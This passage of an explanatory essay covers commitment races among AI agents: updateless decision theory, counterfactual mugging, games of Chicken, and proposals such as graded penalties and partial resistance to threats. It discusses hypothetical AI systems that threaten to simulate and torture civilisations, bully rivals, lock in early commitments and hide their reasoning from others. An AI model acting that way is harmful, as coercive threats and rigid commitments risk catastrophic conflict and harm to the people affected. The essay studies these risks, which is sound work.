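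Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, the leader expands 99% of the time. If the follower sees the leader hold back, that observation is as likely to be wrong as right. The follower then gives way about half the time, and it always gives way when it sees expansion, so the leader gains nothing by holding back more often. The leader averages about 4.78, almost as much as when the follower sees its move perfectly.

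In the laboratory, people behaved much more as van Damme and Hurkens would expect. With 1% noise, 13 of Huck and Müller's 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) reached a similar theoretical conclusion in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. In almost all games, including those with many players, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation survives a little noise.

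Bagwell's argument is weaker in Chicken, because simultaneous play already has an equilibrium in which Bob dares and Alice swerves. That equilibrium survives when Alice's view of Bob's move is noisy, but Bob is no longer guaranteed it, because the noise adds a second equilibrium in which Alice dares whatever she sees and Bob, expecting this, swerves. With a perfect view, Alice would swerve on seeing that Bob was committed to daring. With a noisy one, she can be so sure he has swerved that she dismisses any sign to the contrary as a mistake. If each driver counts on the outcome he or she prefers, they crash, and Alice will have had a defensible reason to disregard evidence that might have saved her.

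Commitment can also weaken when the follower loses something by observing the leader. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the leader's move were hidden. A follower who can already predict the leader's move has no reason to accept that loss. This matters for AI systems, since modelling a rival in detail takes computing power. The paper also finds, however, that commitment regains its value when the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, proves that commitment can keep its full value even when observing reduces the follower's payoff, if the follower chooses how precisely to observe. A target therefore shouldn't rely on imprecise or burdensome observation as a substitute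 for glasses that everyone knows about.

### Thinking as a way of looking

A driver who shuts her eyes stops receiving news of Bob, but an AI agent that closes every channel may still learn about its rival by reasoning about it. If it works out that the rival would go to war unless paid, it has in effect received the threat, although nobody sent one. Kokotajlo's agents influence each other in this way, and some of them never communicate. To stay ignorant, an agent would have to avoid certain lines of thought, and it may need some idea of where they lead to know which ones.

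Schelling remarks that no player can persuasively commit himself to forget something. Software may have an advantage over people here, because a developer might be able to erase what an AI system had worked out, or restore a copy from before it started. The developer would still have to convince the rival that this had been done. An agent that could be trusted to disregard what it knew, as updateless agents are meant to, would not need to forget it.

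### Committing before simulating

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) proposes using this kind of ignorance to end the race. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the opening story, a contented civilisation simulates histories in which things went worse and finds an AI that wants only to make paperclips. This AI has foreseen that others will simulate it, and it threatens to simulate and torture any civilisation that doesn't make paperclips too. The civilisation gives in. According to the proposal, it should have bound itself beforehand never to yield to threats, and to respond to any harm with half as much harm in return. If the paperclip maker simulated such a civilisation, it would see that it had nothing to gain by making the threat.

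Commitments can still clash if everyone commits before simulating the others. The proposal addresses this by letting each agent think for as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided that it hasn't simulated the others and hasn't used so much computing power that they can no longer simulate it. With time to think, each side should settle on a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

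The demands can also come with graded penalties. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's penalty increases the other's shortfall, so the cuts continue until both are left with 47%. The additional half-point penalty discourages gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70%, hoping to meet someone who asked for only 30%, and still have 49% if that failed.

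A note added to the post on 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75%. The worry was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be open to its threats before finishing its own commitment. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent writing its commitment has reason to include an exception for a "rock with an ultimatum", which is a rival that has made itself immovable. The agent will yield to a rock, but only if the rival became one before it could have known of the exception. The exception seems harmless, because yielding to a rock in Chicken loses 1 instead of 10, and the exception can't have encouraged anyone who didn't know about it. But if others reason the same way, an agent wins by becoming a rock, provided it doesn't realise that doing so wins. The proposal was meant to let agents protect themselves through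 ignorance, but the exception also rewards agents that become rocks in ignorance.

A commenter on the post argued that refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become a rock or to make one. If unfair bargainers often hid behind rocks, others would come to suspect all rocks and refuse them, and the trick would stop working. The author came to think that this might be the better model, though it requires refusals to influence minds too simple to simulate the agent refusing. Refusal works best against rocks that someone made on purpose. An agent that became a rock without considering anyone's response would not have been deterred, so refusing its offer only causes the crash. Telling the two apart requires looking into a rock's past, which a clever maker will have disguised.

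The author fell back on a more modest claim, that graded penalties keep a small overlap between commitments from causing disaster. The arithmetic supports this for small overlaps. If both sides demand *D* per cent, with *D* above 50, each ends up with 200 − 3*D* per cent. Two demands of 55% leave each side with 35%, two of 60% leave 20%, and two of two-thirds leave nothing. In Kokotajlo's story of war over rival standards of fairness, system A demanded 66⅔ units out of 100 and system B demanded 50. Under the pie rule, A would get 33⅓ and B 16⅔, so half of the resource would survive. But the rule works only where damage can be done a little at a time, so it can't be applied to two cars meeting head-on.

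## The case that updateless agents need no ignorance

Alice needs her dark glasses only because seeing Bob's commitment would make her swerve. An updateless agent is supposed to be able to see the commitment and still do what it had planned, so it would not need the glasses. It follows the policy that looks best from its prior, even after observations that make another action look better.

### A coin that has already landed

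Wei Dai first described updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all of the AI's memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. An ordinary agent would use X to work out its situation and then predict what Y would cause there. S instead evaluates each possible Y by how the whole world would go if S were an algorithm that returns Y when given X. The choice of Y also affects any other parts of the world that run S or contain something that predicts it.

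*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a version of the algorithm that does most of its computation before receiving any input. It considers every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and computes its expected utility, EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*)*U*(*E*), where the sum runs over possible histories of the world, *E*, *U*(*E*) is the value of a history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the agent implements *f*. When the algorithm receives an input X, it looks up what the best mapping prescribes for X and does that.

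Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) shows how odd the results can be. Omega, an honest being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $1,000 (Nesov used $10,000), but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, and refusing is worth nothing. But Omega explains all this only after the coin has landed heads. You will never see the $1,000, the game won't be repeated, and it is too late to sign a contract forcing you to pay.

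Agents that follow either of the two best-known decision theories refuse. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory by what it would be evidence for. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that these agents would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. An AI built on either theory therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, and such a rewrite is risky.

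An updateless agent pays even though it knows the coin landed heads. Dai models the game as a program that runs once for each side of the coin. In the heads run, S chooses what to do on seeing heads. The tails run contains Omega's prediction of that choice. S can't disregard the tails run when it sees heads, because its choice affects the payment there. If the AI starts with $100, paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $1,100 on tails, an average of $550. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

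S can disregard any part of the world that its answer doesn't affect, and it then behaves much like an agent that updates. In another of Dai's examples, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn with five red and five white balls, and must state the probability of red before each draw. The best policy is to start with 1/2, say 4/9 if the first ball is red, and keep adjusting until the urn is empty. An updateful agent would give the same answers, so an updateless agent also learns from experience where its policy requires it.

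Whether paying is the best policy depends on what else the agent expects to meet, so an agent that never revises its policy needs a sensible prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, a being that rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega also gives $1,000, and the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Refusing is then worth $1,000*p* and paying $450(1 − *p*), so paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%.

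### The blindfold and the broken cars

Suppose that in the game of Chicken, one car in ten has broken steering and can only go straight. Alice can recognise these cars if she looks. All the other drivers can steer, and they predict her policy correctly and make their best response to it.

| Alice's policy | Against drivers who can steer (90%) | Against broken cars (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
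| Swerve for anyone who dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wear a blindfold and always dare | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| Dare, but swerve for broken cars | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |

An updateful driver follows the first policy, and every rival takes advantage of it. The blindfolded driver beats everyone who can steer but loses all she has gained by hitting the broken cars. She could do better by choosing at random. If she dares just over 1 time in 19, the drivers who can steer will still swerve, and she averages about −0.57. But she can't treat working and broken cars differently, as the third policy does. An updateless driver can adopt that policy because she can see a working car heading straight for her and dare anyway.

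An updateless driver can safely swerve for cars that can't steer, because doing so doesn't encourage anyone to drive straight at her. A car with broken steering would have gone straight whatever her policy was, but a driver who can steer goes straight only because he expects her to swerve.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a variant of the mugging to show more generally when an updateless agent should act on what it sees. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the one that counts. In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses. The agent should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega's prediction averages over all the practice tosses it might have shown. The agent should then ignore the tosses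 it saw and pay, because the coin is fair on average. So the agent should act on the practice tosses exactly when Omega's prediction also depends on them.

### Why information should never hurt

An agent that receives information can follow any policy an ignorant agent can, because it can respond to every observation in the same way. So as long as others respond only to an agent's policy, its best policy with information is at least as good as its best policy without it.

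If that is right, an updateless agent has no reason to join a commitment race. Agents race because each fears what it will do once it learns of another's commitment. An agent without that fear can keep studying its rivals and find out in time to respond if one of them has already made an irrevocable commitment. If an agent notices that it wants to avoid learning something, its policy has a fault, and it should fix the policy rather than avoid the information.

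In the example from Mattsson and colleagues, a truthful AI adviser lowered the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. Suppose the defender is updateless and the attacker can predict her policy. She could listen to the adviser but still decline to guess, which would restore her payoff to 3. She can do better by using the information a little less than half the time. The attacker's original move then remains his best, and she averages almost 3.5, which is more than she would get without the adviser.

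Some defenders of updatelessness doubt that updateless agents can race at all. They argue that although an agent needs time to calculate its policy, the calculation only reveals what the policy was always going to be, so finishing early doesn't put an agent first. This is persuasive for agents that have thought everything through. But an agent with limited time still has to decide how much to think about its rival before it acts, and if it stops sooner, the rival has less chance to influence it.

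The general argument also assumes that nobody punishes an agent merely for knowing something. If a sufficiently perverse rival did, the agent would be better off ignorant. But carrying out the punishment would normally harm the rival too, and the rival would gain nothing from it if the agent's policy stayed the same.

A more serious difficulty is that Bob must know Alice's policy. He can see a blindfold from down the road, but to learn that she will ignore what she sees, he has to understand how she makes decisions. If he notices only that her eyes are open, he may take her for an ordinary driver and throw out his steering wheel, and they will crash if she sticks to her policy. A blindfold may therefore still be useful to an agent that can't show others how it decides.

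### Would an updateless agent rewrite itself?

Kokotajlo's agents race by altering their own code, so it matters whether an updateless agent would ever want to alter its own. Demski and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it would not.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on how the agent behaves and not on how it arrives at its behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, such as one where a robot alters its circuits with a soldering iron, there is another under which the robot only pretends to solder and then behaves as the altered robot would have. In a fair world the two policies have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to alter itself.

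Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because no realistic agent could plan its response to every possible situation in one calculation. Dai's original theory has the agent choose its response to one observation at a time, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button in each of two rounds. After the first round it forgets which it pressed, and it is then told that this is the second round. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and otherwise nothing. If it believes it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again. It would have done better to turn itself into an agent that plans both rounds together.

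If we assume that such failures don't occur, this agent has no reason to alter itself either, but that conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumption. A third theorem gets closer to what Demski and colleagues want. Its agent doesn't know what it will choose later, but trusts itself because it knows it will choose by the same procedure. The theorem still assumes that the agent's choices at different points fit together, and it allows only modifications that change a single response. The agent must also not underestimate how well its best choice will turn out, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

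They present all of this as mathematical sketches. For commitment races, the theorems support only the narrow conclusion that an updateless agent has nothing to gain by binding itself, because it already acts as though it were bound. If it would have bound itself to dare, it will dare. Success in the theorems means doing well by the agent's own expectations, so they don't show that two such agents will avoid a crash. The theorems also don't cover agents still working out the consequences of what they know, whose early beliefs Demski and colleagues call "terrible".

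### Resisting just often enough

Alice's policy of swerving for broken cars works as long as nobody breaks a car on purpose. Suppose a driver can disable his own steering and pass it off as an accident. If Alice swerves for every broken car, everyone will do this and she will get −1 each time. If she never swerves for broken cars, nobody will do it, but she will hit the cars that really did break down and average −1 again.

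She can do much better by resisting some of the time. A driver who leaves his steering alone has to swerve for her and gets −1. One who wrecks it gets 0 if she swerves and −10 if she drives straight. If she drives straight at slightly more than one in ten of the cars with broken steering, wrecking it isn't worth it. She then averages about −0.19, which is nearly as good as if nobody could fake a breakdown. This requires her to drive straight at about one in ten of the cars that broke down by accident, so about 1% of all her encounters end in a crash.

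In *How to Give in to Threats without Incentivizing Them*, Mikhail Samin recommends a policy of this kind for threats and unfair demands in general. He credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who described it in a work of fiction. The clearest example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose you think $5 each is fair and the proposer offers you $4, keeping $6. You accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer averages slightly less than $5 and would have earned more by offering $5. If the offer is $1, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/9. You average about $3.33 from the first offer and $0.56 from the second, whereas you would get nothing if you always refused them.

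In Chicken, this policy is milder than the one Alice has followed so far, which is to dare against everyone who can steer. That policy leaves the other driver with −1, and two drivers who both follow it crash. Suppose Alice regards −0.5 each as fair. The drivers can achieve this by both swerving or by tossing a coin to decide who yields. If Bob instead binds himself to dare, Alice dares slightly more than 5% of the time and otherwise swerves. Bob then averages slightly less than −0.5, so the threat gains him nothing.

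The two parties don't need to agree about what is fair. When Kokotajlo's system A demands 66⅔ units out of 100 and B thinks 50 each is fair, B accepts slightly less than 75% of the time under Samin's policy. A would average about 50 units and B about 25, which is better for both than war or the graded penalties in the pie example. But both would still get nothing about a quarter of the time.

The policy can also handle rivals that turn themselves into boulders. Samin would have an agent swerve for natural boulders and resist those that someone created to influence it. If it can't tell them apart, it can resist some of the time. A commenter noted that agents can send boulders instead of becoming them. A company does something like this when it has customers deal with staff who have no authority to negotiate.

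Repeated offers also complicate the ultimatum game. A proposer who can try again might begin by demanding $9. He gets it about half the time, and if you refuse, he offers an even split, so he averages about $7. You could refuse every offer before his last and randomize only on that one, but it can be hard to tell which offer is the last. Refusing to consider any second offer would also rule out deals with someone who had an honest reason to improve the first. When a commenter asked whether anyone could derive these outcomes mathematically from a decision theory, another recalled hearing Yudkowsky call that an open problem.

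### When the threat comes too early

Alice's policy will deter Bob only if he knows about it before he commits. He may have bound himself while expecting her to follow another policy, such as always giving way. His threat would then be a mistake that he can't take back. So even if nobody should threaten a driver like Alice, somebody still might. The people and AI systems that make commitments may also lack foresight. DiGiovanni (2026) warns that either might lock in commitments that rule out changes from which all sides would benefit. The warning appears in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out plans for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

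Resisting only some of the time makes such mistakes much less harmful. Against a rival who is already bound, Alice's policy leads to a crash about 1 time in 20 and gives her an average payoff of −1.45, compared with −1 for always giving way and −10 for never giving way. Suppose a fraction *s* of her rivals have bound themselves regardless of her policy, and the rest respond to it by playing fair. Her average payoff is then −0.5 − 0.95*s*. If she always gave way, everyone would exploit her and she would get −1. So her policy is better than always giving way as long as fewer than 10 in 19 of her rivals are already bound. For a policy of never giving way, the limit is 1 in 19. But even with Samin's policy, crashes happen unless *s* is zero, which the policy doesn't ensure.

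Another commenter on Samin's post argued that threateners and targets are in much the same position. Each wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, so that the other has to adapt. Alice hopes that Bob will learn of her resistance and drop his threats, while Bob hopes that Alice will learn that he makes threats regardless and stop resisting. The commenter accepted that some things, such as cooperation among targets, might favour targets, but thought that others might favour threateners. If every rival were like Bob, Alice would save 0.45 per encounter by always giving way. A threatener who expects her to reason like this has a motive to make himself impossible to deter before she settles on her policy.

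## The case that updatelessness moves the race to an earlier point

An updateless driver can keep to her policy whatever she sees on the road, but she still has to choose that policy based on what she believes at the time. Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that this brings the commitment race back. He accepts that updateless agents need not fear information. But they have to decide in advance which information may affect their actions, and no rule for deciding this works for every prior. Two agents who decide this differently, or both badly, can still crash.

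### Two updateless drivers

Suppose Alice and Bob are both updateless, and each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will dare regardless and a 95% chance that the other will respond to their policy. Always daring is worth −10 × 0.05 = −0.5. Giving way is worth −1, because a rival who foresaw it would dare. So both adopt the policy of always daring, and both get −10 when they meet.

Neither driver is deceived or blindfolded when they crash. Alice sees Bob coming and knows that he won't turn and that she would lose only 1 by swerving. She drives on because she had already allowed for this outcome and judged it unlikely enough to risk. Her mistaken prior keeps her from swerving, just as a false belief would keep a deluded driver from swerving. Because she fixed that prior before learning about Bob, what she learns about him now affects her driving no more than if she were wearing dark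 glasses.

Her prior may have been reasonable, since perhaps 5% of the drivers she knew about really were stubborn. But as with false beliefs, each driver who copies her makes that figure less accurate.

A driver who started from 15% would value daring at −1.5 and give way. The possible meetings have the following results, with Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob's prior is 5% | Bob's prior is 15% |
|---|---|---|
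| Alice's prior is 5% | −10, −10 | 0, −1 |
| Alice's prior is 15% | −1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

These payoffs are the same as in the original game, except that a low prior takes the place of daring. A developer who wanted an updateless system to win its bargains would therefore be tempted to give it an optimistic prior, just as a developer of an ordinary system might be tempted to give it a false belief.

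Gentler policies don't automatically solve this. Samin's policy, under which Alice resists an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable, does much better against a rival who is already bound. But an updateless agent will adopt it only if it looks best from its prior. If 5% of rivals are stubborn and the rest respond to her policy, Samin's policy is worth about −0.55 to Alice, slightly less than the −0.5 she expects from always daring. She would prefer the gentler policy only if she thought more than 10 in 181 rivals, about 5.5%, were stubborn.

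### Thinking as a kind of updating

Thinking longer before choosing would seem to help Alice. In another minute, she might have noticed that Bob was in the same position and likely to reason the same way.

An agent facing a coin toss can judge its policy by the probabilities it held before the coin landed. Logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that computation alone could settle, has no such natural starting point. Soto's example is the trillionth digit of pi. An agent that hasn't worked out whether the digit is odd or even can treat it like a coin, and it may gain from a counterfactual mugging bargain, in which it pays if the digit is even because it would have received more if the digit were odd. If it works out the digit and acts on the answer, it loses that bargain, but it might also need the digit for something else.

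An agent that knew exactly when the digit would be useful could plan around this. If it needed the digit only to answer a quiz show question, it could work out the digit, answer, and then forget it. But agents usually don't know which situations they will face, or even which facts they are able to learn.

If Bob is a program, what he will do is also a logical fact, so Alice can learn about it just by reasoning. If he expects her to keep thinking and to yield once she concludes that he will dare, he will dare. If she stops early and settles on daring, and Bob thinks for longer, he will discover this and yield. If both stop early and dare, they crash. So deciding when to stop thinking is itself a game of Chicken, in which stopping early is the equivalent of daring.

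Soto's argument centres on a trade-off. The more Alice lets her actions depend on what she learns about Bob, the better she can avoid a crash, but the more easily he can bully her.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He recalls that when he first heard of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he couldn't bind himself.

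Early beliefs can be very poor. Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) discusses a version of updateless decision theory that decides for itself how long to think before choosing a policy. This version could compensate for bad early beliefs by first choosing to think more, but only if those beliefs are good enough to show how unreliable they are. Logical induction, which Demski considers the best available theory of logical uncertainty, guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs after a short time.

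Ideally, an agent's early beliefs would allow for everything it might later work out, so its policy could specify a response to each discovery. Demski reports that nobody has found a way to build such beliefs. Two years earlier, Demski (2017) had proposed in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that an agent think for a short, fixed time before choosing its policy. This proposal left open how an agent could avoid the chaos of very early beliefs without also learning things it would have done better to ignore. Thinking for longer would improve the agent's beliefs, but it would also give a rival more opportunity to settle on a policy first.

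### Why not learn everything and then decide what to use?

An agent doesn't have to act on everything it knows, so it might seem that Alice could study Bob as much as she liked and decide afterwards which discoveries to use.

Soto replies that the same problem returns when Bob's opponent decides what knowledge to use. Suppose she has learned that Bob will dare whatever she does. If her decision takes account of this, she will use the knowledge, because she loses 10 by ignoring it and only 1 by using it. Bob, who expected this, wins. If her decision doesn't take account of it, she is following a rule she fixed beforehand, and the rule is only as good as her beliefs at the time. Keeping the dangerous knowledge in a separate part of her mind doesn't help, because some part of her still has to decide when to use it.

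Soto doesn't dispute that an agent can learn safely once its policy is fixed, and he grants that he had caricatured updateless agents by describing them as scared to learn. He worries about how the agent fixes its policy. An agent that has thought of everything can choose the best response to each possible discovery, but a real agent has to choose after thinking of only some of those discoveries, and it may decide not to let further thought influence it.

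A commenter on Soto's post proposed a compromise in which an agent stays updateless about what it observes but always updates on what it computes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would still pay after an ordinary coin toss, but not in the version with the digit of pi. Demski leans toward a similar view. He still thinks it is wise to be updateless about ordinary facts and doubts that it makes sense for logical ones, but he is uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

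The compromise would remove the pressure to stop thinking if everyone adopted it. Soto doubts that observations and computations can be cleanly separated, but his more serious objection is that some agents may not adopt the compromise. If Bob fixes his policy early, and Alice can work out by computation alone that he will dare, then under the compromise she treats his choice as fixed and swerves. She gets −1, and Bob gains by not following the compromise himself. The commenter was willing to accept some losses like this for a simpler theory. That may be worthwhile for Alice if few rivals are like Bob, but those rivals still have a reason to race.

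### A competition to decide first

Demski describes an updateless agent as trying to win a "most meta" competition. It doesn't want to look at any information until it has found the best way to use it. It wants to announce its rules first, so that everyone else has to react to them, but it also wants to understand in detail how everyone will react.

Updatelessness works well against updateful agents, because they take the updateless agent's policy as given and respond as best they can. But two updateless agents each want the other to be the one who responds. Each tries to work out how the other's behaviour depends on its own, and must do so without letting what it learns about the other influence it too soon. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

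Choosing a policy also becomes harder as the time for it shrinks. In Chicken, Alice has four policies for responding to Bob's two actions. If Bob has the same four policies and she wants a response to each of them, she has 2⁴ = 16 rules to choose from, and if he has those 16 rules too, she has 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Each step up could give her more control over Bob, but only if he can work out which rule she has chosen, so she also needs to choose early and keep the rule simple. Demski concludes that agents who compete in this way have to make more complicated decisions with less capable reasoning.

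He compares updateless agents to people who try to coordinate by writing down their decisions simultaneously, without seeing each other's. Ordinary agents may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can draw on experience of how others behave. In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn it by playing repeatedly, or by imagining that they do. An agent that refuses to be influenced by such learning can use much less information to work out which equilibrium it is in. Learning doesn't guarantee a good result, since repeated play has many bad equilibria, but it does give players a way to reach the same equilibrium.

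DiGiovanni reaches much the same conclusion in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He accepts that updatelessness might prevent careless commitments, such as those of an agent that never considered some other fair way of dividing the gains. But two updateless agents that each refuse to let the other's demands influence them are still playing simultaneous Chicken, and they may judge their chances from different priors.

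### Would capable agents converge?

Yudkowsky, whose idea underlies Samin's policy, expects capable agents to avoid commitment races. He thinks these races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a rival who seems committed. According to Soto, Yudkowsky believes superintelligences will be clever enough to coordinate on a Pareto-optimal outcome, one where no agent could do better without another doing worse.

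A small change to the 5% example shows why this is plausible. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability *t* that Bob's reasoning mirrors hers, so that he will dare if she dares and swerve if she swerves. Otherwise, he responds to her policy as before. Daring is then worth −10*t* and swerving is worth −0.5*t* − (1 − *t*), so she should swerve if *t* is above 2/21, or about 9.5%. Even a 1 in 10 chance that Bob reasons as she does is therefore enough for her to swerve, and if he makes the same calculation, they won't crash.

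DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that agents' reasoning will match even this well. Two AIs could accept the same decision theory but model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or use different shortcuts in their calculations. The most effective way to bargain also depends on the other party, so AIs that developed among different rivals may have learned different methods. They may also face important bargains before they are especially capable. Yudkowsky recommends committing to a fair demand and resisting unfair ones, but this avoids conflict only if rivals do the same or adapt to those who do, and DiGiovanni sees no guarantee of either.

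Demski thinks agents who step back to an earlier point of view are less likely to share a prior. People's beliefs resemble each other because people have spent a long time dealing with the same world, so agents who set aside what they have learned also set aside what made their beliefs alike. A shared prior isn't enough in any case, since the two drivers with priors of 5% agreed perfectly.

Greater intelligence may not help as much as one would expect. Soto points out that some tasks stay equally hard as an agent improves, such as beating a human at Go, while others become harder, such as beating a copy of oneself. He thinks reaching a Pareto-optimal bargain is more like the second kind of task. Cleverer agents can find more reliable ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to cheat and get a slightly larger share. Coordination could still improve faster than cheating, but that would need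 a separate argument.

Soto lists several things that would have to go right, including that most superintelligences settle on the same degree of updatelessness and can easily avoid commitment races when they deal with one another directly. He is confident that this is at most 80% likely, and his own estimate is below 50%. Both figures are informal judgements about easy coordination among *most* superintelligences, so they don't imply that war is likely.

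Kokotajlo doubts that any simple decision rule will be enough. He has suggested that many people, with their untidy habits and norms, might do better among varied agents than the best possible algorithm of the usual kind. But he also sees reasons for hope. An agent that expects to meet others who resist exploitation has much less reason to bully them, and real AI systems are unlikely to start out as the pure consequentialists of his original post. He expects AI systems to handle these problems better than people do, but still considers the risk unacceptably high. DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects mainly to the arguments that treat this as certain.

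Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Alice would be saved if she considered, before fixing her policy, that Bob might reason as she does, and if Bob had the same thought. Soto thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe, but he worries that a young AI system will notice the argument for committing early while its other beliefs are still strange, and will act on it before they improve. Kokotajlo has suggested that such a system could keep thinking about bargaining in general and put off thinking about what particular adversaries might commit to. This would probably help, but the two kinds of thinking are hard to separate, since the thought that would have saved Alice was partly about Bob.

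### Agents that are hard to predict

An updateless policy influences a rival only if the rival can predict it better than chance. Another commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argued that an agent could easily make itself unpredictable. It could use quantum randomness, which no rival can predict however much computing power it has. Or, just before the crash, it could hash obscure details from its own past and let one digit of the result decide whether it swerves. This takes little computation, but to predict the outcome, a rival would need to know the agent's whole history.

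Suppose Bob moves first and can't tell what Alice will do if he dares. If he thinks there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that she will dare too, he does better to yield. So being unpredictable can protect Alice without any early commitment. But Bob then has to rely on what he believes about drivers in general. If his prior gives only a 5% chance that she will dare, he will dare, and she must then either yield or crash.

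Unpredictability removes one reason to hurry. If Alice knows that nobody can discover her policy, she gains nothing by settling it before Bob thinks about her. But an agent that wants to deter others or cooperate with them will try to be as easy to read as possible. One commenter on Demski's post warned that an agent that thinks for too long might miss a chance to cooperate because others can no longer predict it. Agents that hide their reasoning to avoid exploitation may therefore also prevent the mutual understanding that Yudkowsky's hopes depend on.

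### What selection would favour

Even if updateless agents sometimes crash into each other, training or competition might produce more of them. Soto compares them to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. Suppose someone can bet repeatedly at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Staking everything each time gives the highest average, about six times the original sum after ten bets, but that average comes entirely from the 0.6% of gamblers who win all ten. Everyone else has nothing. The Kelly rule, which here means staking a fifth of one's money each time, gives a lower average but never leads to ruin. An agent that always dares because its prior says others will yield is like the gambler who stakes everything. An updateful agent gives up some bargaining strength, but it avoids the worst outcome by adapting to its rival.

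Soto also acknowledges that updateful agents may lose most of what they own to rivals who exploit them. Which effect matters more depends on how easily agents can recover from small losses. Suppose each agent starts with 10 units, loses 1 unit when it gives way, and is destroyed by a crash. An agent that always gives way, and is exploited every time, has nothing left after ten encounters. If 5% of rivals are stubborn, an agent that always dares has a 60% chance of surviving that long. But if each agent also earns 1 unit per encounter, the one that gives way can continue indefinitely, while the one that dares has less than a 1% chance of surviving 100 encounters. The comparison with cautious betting is therefore most convincing where agents have a steady income and a single conflict can destroy them.

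Neither result shows that selection would favour updateless reasoning itself. DiGiovanni notes that an agent using causal decision theory can commit in advance to any policy it expects to be profitable. If stubborn agents prosper, selection may favour updateless agents no more than agents that bind themselves by ordinary means. He also cites research in which some reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a system by rewarding its results, favoured behaviour like that of causal decision theory.

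Some related evidence comes from a language model trained on twin prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the twin version, the other player is a copy that reasons in the same way. Causal decision theory still recommends betrayal, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on games of this kind. Over 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct, and its answers to abstract questions shifted too.

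The experiment shows that training on games can change which decision theory a model endorses, and here it moved the model away from the theories that updateless agents follow. It doesn't show how the model would act against a rival in Chicken, and the researchers want to measure the effect in more realistic settings. But the result fits Soto's suggestion that a superintelligence's decision theory may depend heavily on how it was trained. If so, developers could influence whether it fixes its policies early, even without meaning to.

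## The case for reopening commitments when new possibilities come to mind

An updateless agent that committed too early might still avoid a crash if it could reconsider after noticing something its prior had left out. Macé and colleagues propose a rule for when an agent should do this. An agent that commits sooner is likely to have missed more, and they worry that early AI systems will commit before thinking of everything relevant, such as a standard of fairness that another party might hold.

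### Thinking of a possibility and learning a fact

Awareness growth happens when someone conceives of a possibility she had not considered at all, such as when she discovers halfway through a board game that it has a rule she had never imagined. In ordinary updating, an agent changes the probability of something it had already considered. The usual formula for updating can't deal with awareness growth, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities that already had some. If Alice is certain that every driver responds to her policy, no amount of updating will make her think that some drivers don't.

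A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its policy even when it becomes aware of new possibilities. This makes it consistent, but its policy never accounts for possibilities its prior left out. It may not even be able to carry out the policy, for example if a newly discovered rule forbids the move it had planned.

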